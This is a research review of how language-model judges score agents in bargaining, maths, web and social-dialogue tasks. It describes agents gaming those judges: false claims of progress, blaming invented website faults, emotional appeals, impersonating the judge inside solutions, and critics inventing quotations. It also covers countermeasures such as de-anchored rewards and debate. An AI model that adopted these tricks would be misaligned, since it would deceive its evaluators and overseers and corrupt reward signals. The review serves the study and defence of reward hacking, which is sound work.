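In a small first study, two agents built on gpt-5-mini attempted 50 tasks. One had instructions to report problems faithfully, the other to sound confident and play problems down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points in one case and 22.9 in the other.

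Instructions about style can also change what an agent does, so the main experiment used finished runs. The researchers had a language model rewrite only the reasoning in 800 of them, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine judges then scored both versions. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge passes.

Changes in style had modest effects. Making the reasoning sound more competent raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 points, and making it sound more careful had a smaller effect. False claims of progress raised the rate most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. In one run, the task was to book from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. The judge first failed the run, then passed it after the reasoning was rewritten to claim that the agent had chosen the right date, even though the wrong click was still in the record.

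Another kind of rewrite shifted the blame to invented faults in the website. Of the rewrites, this is probably the closest to an agent excusing a selfish move by pointing to its circumstances. It raised the error rate by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for o4-mini, more than doubling o4-mini's rate.

A judge of a bargaining game would usually read text, so it matters whether the errors came from misreading images. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, false claims of progress still added 17.5 points for GPT-4o, compared with 27.3 with screenshots. These claims also reversed 33% of its correct failure verdicts with captions and 42% with screenshots. Since a failure counts as 0 and a success as 1, these reversal rates are rough estimates of $s$, though probably a little high because some verdicts would change on a second reading anyway.

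A payoff table is easier to check than a shopping trip, so a game judge might catch more false claims. But the web judges missed some plainly visible contradictions.

### Appeals that add no facts

Some persuasion makes no claim about what happened in the task. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took wrong solutions to maths problems, added seven kinds of appeal, and asked 14 language models to mark the solutions from 0 to 5. Some appeals flattered the judge, some asked for sympathy, and others cited experts or popular agreement. The most effective kind suggested that the judge had approved similar work before.

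The effects were small. Across six sets of problems and the four judges with detailed results, that appeal raised scores in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 3.55% when it worked. Hwang and colleagues leave the failures out of their averages, which makes the weaker appeals look more effective than they were. The average gain they report for pleas for sympathy is 0.89%, but these pleas raised scores in only 7 of 24 cases, and over all 24 they lowered scores by about 1%. When GPT-4o was the judge, claiming that most people agreed lowered the score on all six sets. An agent that pleads hardship or claims popular support could therefore score worse than one that makes no appeal.

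Combining appeals worked better. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the best pair raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the problem set.

To compare these results with the constructed example, the table below converts them into $s$, the share of the missing marks that the words recovered. If an appeal raises a wrong solution's score from 3 to 3.2 out of 5, it recovers 0.2 of a mark out of the missing 2, so $s = 0.1$. The last column gives the weight on payoff above which an agent in the example would do better by keeping everything than by splitting equally.

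| Words added | Judge | Share excused, $s$ | Keeping everything pays when $w$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 | 0.67 |
| Best single appeal, maths | GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Best single appeal, maths | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Best single appeal, maths | GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Best pair of appeals, maths | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| False progress, web tasks with captions | GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.57 |
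| False progress, web tasks with screenshots | GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.54 |

None of these values reaches the 0.5 that the agent would need at equal weights. With GPT-4o, false claims recovered far more than appeals did, but the tasks were too different for the size of the gap to mean much. An agent that keeps trying new appeals during training could recover more than these figures show.

Fairness is more open to interpretation than arithmetic, so wording may influence moral verdicts more. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on moral situations in which the narrator expressed either a positive or a negative emotion. The act stayed the same, and the emotion had no direct connection to it. Positive emotions made the models rate the act as more acceptable and negative emotions made them rate it as less acceptable, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no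 verdicts. More capable models were less susceptible. Hwang and colleagues found no such pattern with size. GPT-4o was easier to sway than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 70B was easier to sway than the 8B version.

Researchers have also written material that would suit a test of justifications in games. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses versions of moral dilemmas in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, or says that friends agree, while the events stay the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses versions that spell out the good a rule-breaking act would do. An experimenter could add the same kinds of sentence to 6–4, 7–3 and 9–1 splits and measure $s$ separately for each split.

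### Which remedies helped

The easiest remedy is to warn the judge that the agent's account may be unreliable. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning reduced the damage done by false progress claims from 7.5 points to 3 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. For Pixtral-12B, a smaller model, the damage fell only from 36 to 32. Giving the judge a list of requirements to check also helped some models, but less consistently. In the maths study, telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals and left others about as effective as before.

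Giving judges more computation had mixed results. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts reduced errors somewhat. False progress claims raised GPT-4o's false positives by about 93% with 4 votes and 84% with 32. (These appear to be relative increases, because the same study reports a single effect as both 27.3 points and 93.8%.) Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced its increase from about 36% to 22%. But when Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 14B to reason step by step, the appeals tended to work better, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its own reasoning. That result comes from one fairly small model on one set of problems, so it may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

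In the web study, strong warnings or removing the agent's reasoning reduced the rate of reversed verdicts by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but also lowered recall, the share of real successes that the judge recognises, by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that the judges became stricter without getting better at telling real progress from invented progress.

Removing the agent's words may remove less useful information in a bargaining game than in a web task. A judge of a web task needs the agent's reasoning partly to understand the purpose of a series of clicks, whereas a judge can understand a division of ten tokens without it. The bargaining judge would still not see any honest reason the agent had for an unequal offer.

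### Whether judges favour fairness without being asked

A designer can make a judge prosocial deliberately, by writing "reward fair offers" in the prompt, or accidentally, by asking only whether the agent played well when the model marks down selfish moves that the rules allow. There is little evidence on the accidental case, and the closest results come from experiments in which models could punish a player but didn't score anyone.

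Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had four models and 1,017 people watch one player divide 30 points with another, who had to accept. The divisions ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. Each observer had 10 points and could spend 0 to 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings, but gained nothing by doing so.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high, and cost generally affected their rates less. In a similar game in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 also punished unequal divisions often, whatever their structure.

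These results suggest that some models treat unequal but legal divisions as wrong, but the set-up encouraged them to. The instructions offered punishment as an option, and each model played a persona whose description included a score for sensitivity to injustice. The models also had to rate their emotions before deciding, and they were less likely to punish when Liu and colleagues dropped those ratings. Emotional cues also mattered in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), where Qwen3 refused unfair ultimatum offers more often after the experimenters induced sadness or disgust.

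We also can't infer what score a model would give from its tendency to punish. In the healthcare cases of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models held patients about as responsible for harmful behaviour as people did, but refused to act on that assessment. These models' actions evidently don't always match their judgments, so a model that punishes a 16–14 split might still give it a decent score.

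A judge that scored the way these models punish would make gradual drift towards selfishness harder. Suppose it gives 1 to an equal split and 0 to everything else, and that, as before, $w = 0.5$ and words excuse 60% of the shortfall. An agent that keeps all 10 units and justifies it still earns more than it would by splitting equally. But an agent that keeps 6 units and justifies it earns only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for an equal split, and it would have to keep more than 9 to beat the equal split. An agent that changes its offers in small steps would probably never get that far.

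## What happens when agents are trained against a language-model judge

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the wording and measured how judges reacted to it. Training is a harder test for a judge because the agent gets a score after every attempt and learns to repeat whatever raises it. The most direct experiment would be to train an agent on a prosocial judge's scores in a bargaining game, let the agent justify its moves, and record its payoff separately. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

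The clearest indirect evidence comes from mathematics, where an answer key shows when a judge is wrong. A few experiments with negotiating agents are closer to this topic, but none can show whether an agent got a larger share because of what it said.

### The closest experiments with negotiating agents

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, came nearest. Their agent is a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about the house before and after the conversation, and a formula compares those beliefs with the truth:

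$$D = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_{\text{end}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_{\text{start}} \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of the house's true features, $b$ is the buyer's beliefs about them, and $n$ is the number of messages the seller sent. $D$ is positive if the conversation left the buyer further from the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures of deception, and this one agreed best with human ratings.

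They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep $D$ low. On a normalised scale, the trained seller scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. It was also less successful at the selling task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. Training for honesty probably didn't cause this drop, because all five agents that learned from scored conversations ended up between 0.39 and 0.41, including one that was meant to learn only to sell.

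The experiment shows that training on a judge's score can reduce deception when the judge has the facts. It can't show whether the agent learned to fool the judge, because it used the same measure as both the reward and the test. Honesty is also different from fairness, since a seller can describe a house accurately and still drive a hard bargain.

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that was closer to prosocial. Qwen3-14B negotiated with a frozen copy of itself over dilemmas such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. It then wrote a summary justifying the agreement, and GPT-4o-mini scored the summary from 0 to 5 on a standard that includes benevolence. But neither negotiator had points to win, so neither could do better at the other's expense. The training also updated the model only on the negotiation, not on the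 wording of the summary, which probably limited how much it could learn to polish its justifications.

Other projects use judges for narrower purposes. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, a 2025 project on hotel-price negotiation, the judge deducts points for misconduct such as contacting third parties, but doesn't assess whether the price is fair. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards dialogue agents for pursuing goals and maintaining relationships. It uses judges for both training and evaluation, so the same blind spot could affect both.

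Researchers who can compute payoffs have tended to train agents without a judge. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, and a program calculates the reward from what the seller gets. It does not reward individual turns because that would require a judge or a rule of thumb, and either would build in assumptions about good strategy. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also rewards only outcomes, in six bargaining and allocation games, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains agents on their payoffs in social dilemmas.

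### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model wrote four answers to each training question, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the answers against the answer key but did not use the results in training.

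In the main experiment, Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and had it return short answers in a fixed format. This kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess. Over two rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The model was both agent and judge, so it might have become a more lenient judge. To check this, Zhou froze the original judge, which accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, no more elaborate, and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

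A judge without an answer key can either solve the problem or check whether the answer looks right. Zhou argues that judges mostly do the second, so their verdicts measure plausibility. The best evidence is that the same 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the agent's answers. It could have caught most of the mistakes, but it accepted about nine in ten.

Zhou showed the answers to judges from other model families and to a larger model from the same family, but this helped less than one might hope.

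| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the agent's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows a strict ensemble, which fails an answer if it gets even one rejection. It still let through 55% of the errors. That was the lowest rate in three runs, and the average was 65%.

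If the three judges made unrelated mistakes, few wrong answers would get past all of them. But suppose each judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility $t$ rises. If $q_i(t)$ is the chance that judge $i$ accepts, then even when the judges are otherwise independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(t)\,q_2(t)\,q_3(t)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[q_1(t)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(t)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(t)]$$

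The left side is the share of wrong answers that all three judges accept, and the right side is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the run shown in the table, all three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected. An agent that makes its answers more plausible also raises all three acceptance rates at once. When Zhou used the ensemble's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

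### How large the gap can get

A judge can overrate an agent only when the agent is wrong. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,m \ \le\ 1-a$$

This bound follows from the definitions, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close training gets to it. With reasoning suppressed, the largest possible gap was 79 points, and training produced a gap of 74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84%, so the gap couldn't exceed 16 points, and it reached 9. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model got right 89% of the time, training didn't inflate the judge's verdicts.

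Zhou's decision to suppress reasoning therefore explains much of the 74-point gap. But a difficult task can also keep accuracy low. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems when it was allowed to reason normally. Zhou had it write 16 programs for each problem and picked the one that the judge rated highest. This selection alone widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose from 27% to 29%.

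Agents don't always learn to exploit the judge during training. Zhou ran the same procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, without a significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is based on the idea that the agent's answer anchors the judge, pulling the judge's view of the problem towards it. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the agent's answer throughout.

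The "de-anchored" reward takes this further by hiding the agent's answer while the judge solves the problem. The agent earns the reward only if the two answers match exactly. The judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. When Zhou trained agents on this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The reward prevented the hacking, but the agents' accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

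Answering first requires a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but slightly increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be matched exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried giving the judge an opponent's criticisms to consider. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was overseeing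 a more capable system for most of the training.

The training worked as follows:

1. A solver writes a solution. It also reasons privately beforehand, but the judge doesn't see that part.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, $r$, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

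A single model played both the solver and the critic, and learned from both roles. The comparison runs used a solver without a critic, with rewards from either the judge or the answer key.

| Reward for the solver | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge and the answer key, or about 45%. Its effect after the peak matters more than this small gain in peak accuracy. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful when there is no answer key, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

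Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a single agent trained on the judge's reward learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. The agent used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. During training, impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

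The critic also tried to sway the judge. It found real gaps in the solutions, but added bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, it won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, although they may have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

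One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but its reward still depended on the solver losing. By late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

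### Judges outside mathematics

Computer tasks allow a similar comparison because a program can check whether the agent did what the user asked. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports on agents trained on three applications with several judges, with such a check run on every attempt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that looked for software defects and an automatic process that kept revising the agent's prompt to raise a judge's score for its reasoning. The table compares these results with Zhou's main experiment, in percentage points.

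| Task and judge | Change in the judge's pass rate | Change on the independent check |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, the agent's own judge | +22 | −1 |
| Computer tasks, CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 |
| Computer tasks, SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 |
| Computer tasks, OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 |
| Defect finding, revised prompts only | +56.9 | 0 |

The choice of judge made a large difference in the computer tasks. About five-sixths of the improvement measured by CUAJudge did not appear in the independent check, compared with under a third for SeekJudge. In the defect-finding case, the agent had only learned to phrase its reasoning in ways the judge scored highly. Its developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small sample, but it agreed only 52% of the time on the full set. A designer who tests a fairness judge on a handful of negotiations could similarly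 overestimate its accuracy.

The problem also occurs in longer conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained agents in multi-turn dialogue with simulated users and scored them with a reward model, which is built to predict which replies people prefer. The agents' reward scores kept rising, but their performance on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. Among other habits, they learned to ask several questions at once.

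Agents trained against a language-model judge mostly learned to make their work look better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied agents whose only task was to persuade. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each character chose between two messages, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. A separate model then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content.

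Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The sales task is the closest to bargaining, but its effects were smaller than the percentages in the abstract suggest. With one training method, Llama's pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%, but its pitches hardly sold better than before, so it is hard to say that the model misrepresented products because that worked.

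*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study of models trained for user satisfaction, found a much larger effect. After training, the rate at which the models made positive claims rose from 21% to 85% when the truth was unknown, and from 12% to 68% when it was negative. An agent that learns to please its listener may therefore start to make groundless claims, and a false plea of need in a bargaining game is one such claim.

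### From mathematics to fairness

The finding most likely to carry over is that a judge that seems fairly hard to persuade in a single test can become much easier to persuade when agents are trained against it. Some of the tricks don't depend on the subject. A solver can impersonate the judge without using any mathematics, and a bargaining agent that writes free text could do the same.

It is less clear that selfish play would follow. In the mathematics experiments, the agents gave wrong answers partly because they couldn't reliably find the right ones. An agent dividing ten units, however, can always offer five. In Zhou's formula, this means $a$ can reach 1 and the gap can shrink to zero.

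In the constructed example, selfish play raised the agent's reward only when that reward included the agent's own payoff. The mathematics experiments have no such incentive, because a wrong answer has no value apart from the judge's approval. They support the idea that training can increase $s$, the share of unfairness that the judge excuses because of the agent's words, but they don't show how an agent would trade a lower score from the judge for a larger payoff.

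Fairness can be easier or harder to check than mathematics, depending on what the judge can see. If it sees that one player got 8 units and the other got 2, it can compare the amounts without solving anything. But in the contract negotiations of *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, each side has private weights for the terms. A judge that read only the conversation couldn't work out who had done better, so it would have to rely on how reasonable each side sounded.

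Kenton and colleagues expect subjective tasks to be harder for judges, because there is no objective answer to check a persuasive but bad argument against. For these tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, not used in training, as a stand-in for the truth. Zhou's results are a reason for caution, because Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers from a much smaller model. Games allow a better check, because a program can compute both players' payoffs without reading the conversation.

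Payoffs alone don't show whether a division was fair, since a 7–3 split may be reasonable if one player did most of the work. But an experimenter can decide in advance who does more of the work and vary this between episodes. If the agent keeps 7 units and claims to have done more in every episode, the experimenter knows which of those claims are false and can count how often the judge accepts them.

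A counterpart to Zhou's remedy would be to show the judge the facts of the game first and have it write down what it considers a fair division before looking at the agent's offer and reasons. Nobody has shown that this works for fairness, and it would fail if the judge lacked the relevant facts, such as what a chip was worth to each player in van Dijk and colleagues' first experiment. Designers could also test the judge on common excuses before training, though such a test can't cover excuses that nobody has thought of yet. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) identifies which published tricks an agent exploits when it trains against a given judge.

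The other player could be the critic, since it knows what the deal is worth to it and has a reason to object when the agent's account is misleading. But if it earns more whenever the agent's score falls, it has the same reason to object to a fair division. In the mathematics debates, the critic's quibbles about a problem's wording rarely won a majority of the judge's verdicts, as long as the judge could work through the solution itself. A judge of fairness has less to check such complaints against, so it might favour whichever player complains more convincingly.

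## Judge scores and game results in social-skills training

Researchers who train language models in social skills have to score conversations that have no answer key, so most use a language-model judge. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced a scoring scheme that many of these judges follow. Language models play two characters, each with a profile and a private goal, such as agreeing on a price or persuading a friend to do something. The characters can speak, gesture and act. A judge then reads the dialogue and scores each character on seven dimensions.

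| Dimension | Range | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | making progress towards the character's private goal |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | gaining money or goods |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | improving the relationship with the other character |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | breaking no moral rules or laws |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | revealing none of the character's secrets |
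| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | learning something new and important |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | behaving naturally and in character |

The overall score is the plain average of the dimension scores. The goal and financial-benefits scores reward a character for getting its way, although a character whose goal is to make peace gets a high goal score for making peace. The relationship and social-rules scores reward a character for being considerate, or at least for seeming so. But the social-rules score cannot rise above 0, so a generous character gets the same mark as one that does nothing wrong. Only the relationship score gives extra marks for consideration, and warm words can improve a relationship as well as a fair deal can.

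In one worked example for human raters, Donovan wants to watch a comedy with his friend Noah. He argues for it politely, offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and gets his way. He scores 9 for goal, 3 for relationship and −1 for financial benefits, because of the tea. Scoring is harder when one character gains at the other's expense, since the judge has to work out from the conversation who gained what.

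### Credit for single utterances

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, mainly by having models imitate highly rated dialogues. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, went further and gave the agent a reward for every utterance:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and each finished dialogue gets a score $G$ for goal completion.
2. GPT-4o rereads the whole dialogue and gives each utterance $a_t$ a number $A_t$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The utterance's mark is $r_t = G \cdot A_t$, so an utterance rated 0.5 in a dialogue that scored 9 gets 4.5.
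3. The same procedure produces marks for relationship and knowledge. After rescaling each dimension to run from 0 to 1, Yu and colleagues average the three:

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_{t,\text{relationship}} + r_{t,\text{knowledge}} + r_{t,\text{goal}}\right)$$

4. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B learns to predict this average from the dialogue up to that utterance.
5. The agent, another Qwen2.5-7B, first imitates GPT-4o's dialogues. It then practises writing single utterances and receives the reward model's prediction as its reward.

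The trained agent did much better when GPT-4o marked each utterance after seeing the whole conversation. Its goal score on the 14 hardest scenarios was 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only the dialogue leading up to each utterance.

Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim in a negotiation can help secure a better outcome. Because utterances are marked by their contribution to the goal, such a claim can earn a high $A_t$, and the formula contains no term for whether the claim was true. The relationship mark might offset this, but probably only if the other character or the judge noticed that the claim was misleading.

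If we leave out knowledge, the goal and relationship scores count equally, much like payoff and the judge's score at $w = 0.5$ in the constructed example. But here a language model estimates both parts, so an agent could raise even its goal score by sounding successful.

The table shows the hard-scenario scores that GPT-4o gave to agents trained with different rewards. Their partner was always the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o.

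| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Financial benefits | Secret | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 0.59 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 1.16 | −0.26 | −0.06 |

Rewarding only the relationship score raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal score itself. This may be because considerate characters achieve their goals more often, or because GPT-4o gives higher goal scores to pleasant conversations. The financial scores fit the second explanation slightly better, because they rose with the goal reward and hardly changed with the relationship reward, but many of the goals have nothing to do with money.

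The agent with all three rewards did best on goal and financial benefits but became worse at keeping secrets, which its reward didn't cover. Across all 90 scenarios, its secret score fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and in one run with different weights it fell to −1.31. These drops are small on a ten-point scale, though a small average drop can include a few serious leaks. The social-rules score was close to 0 for every agent, so adding it to the reward would have given the agent very little to learn from.

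With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent got a goal score of 7.17 on the hard scenarios, slightly above the 6.97 GPT-4o got in the same role. On the full set, it scored 8.31, compared with 8.19 for GPT-4o and 8.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether the gains were real

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent did not hack its reward. They count a gain as reward hacking if it appears only with one partner or one evaluator, or if it disappears when people do the rating. They replaced GPT-4o with four other evaluators, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. With every evaluator, the agent's goal score was 0.86 to 1.49 points higher than the imitation-only model's.

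The five rising scores are good evidence that the agent didn't just learn quirks of GPT-4o, but weak evidence that it became better at the task. Errors can carry over from one judge to another, so the scores could also have risen because the agent became more convincing to language models in general. When Zhou trained models on school mathematics, judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers, while accuracy stayed flat.

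The agent's average utterance also grew from 37 words to 77, and its conversations grew from about 14 turns to about 20. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of richer conversation, since agents in training sometimes collapse into short, templated replies. But language-model judges tend to favour longer text, and all five evaluators could share that bias.

The human ratings are more informative. Four trained annotators rated 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced them.

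| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of highly rated dialogues (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for goal | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

When a goal reward replaced imitation in training, human raters' scores rose by 0.39 points and GPT-4o's by 0.37. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's scores by another 0.60 points but human raters' scores by only 0.09. Most of this second gain may therefore exist only in the judge's scores. With 28 conversations per method, the gap between GPT-4o and the human raters could also be noise.

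Changing the partner is a better test in one respect, because a different partner can change how the conversation ends. The agent's gain over the imitation-only model ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, its average across all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. GPT-4o still did the scoring, so we can't tell whether Claude conceded less or the agent's usual approach merely looked less impressive.

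Settling the question would require a result that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the conversation. In scenarios about money or goods, the characters could enter their final deal on a form, and a program could compute each side's payoff, meaning what its share was worth to it. If the agent's relationship score rose in training while its partner's payoff fell, the agent would have learned to sound fair while keeping more for itself. If the goal score rose and neither payoff changed, the judge would have been rewarding presentation. This wouldn't work for goals such as comforting a friend, which have no payoff to compute. Yu and colleagues also tested their agent for toxic language and on moral questions and found no harm, but they acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

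In a later paper on SOTOPIA, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry, asking whether agents learn human-like social reasoning or only "shortcut utterances". They also note that a judge's goal scores vary between nearly identical dialogues. Their agent writes a strategy, then several candidate replies. If the judge's goal scores for the replies differ by more than a threshold, the replies are rewarded for goal progress. Otherwise, a second judge rewards them for following the strategy.

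This prevents the agent from learning from small random differences in the scores. It doesn't help against a phrase that reliably raises the judge's scores. If only one reply contains the phrase, the scores will spread out, and the reward will then come from the judge's scores, which the phrase has raised.

### Games in which rules decide the result

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids judges by using 22 games whose rules determine every player's score. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining over tokens, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and hidden-role games such as Werewolves, where some players secretly work against the rest. Ten models played 4,588 episodes against one another.

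He and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, score every player on the SOTOPIA dimensions, so its judgments can be compared with game results. Across the 18 competitive games, 15,501 pairs of players earned different amounts in the same episode. The judge gave the higher earner the higher overall score in 92.5% of these pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without the goal dimension, the figure was 81.0%.

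The transcripts included the outcomes, so the judge could read who had won. A program that copied the result into the score would have reached 100%. The figure therefore shows that the judge's scores match the game results, but not that the judge would notice an unfair division or a misleading excuse.

For a prosocial judge, such high agreement would be a bad sign. If one player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and the other defects, the defector earns more. A judge counts as agreeing with that result if it gives the defector the higher score, which a judge of fairness should not do. The 92.5% figure pools all the games, and hidden-role games account for 43% of the episodes, so it doesn't show how the judge scored the prisoner's dilemma.

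The 81% is harder to interpret. It could mean that the judge gives winners higher scores in general, including for relationships and believability. But the stronger models also talked more naturally and kept more secrets, so they may have deserved higher scores on those dimensions whether or not they won.

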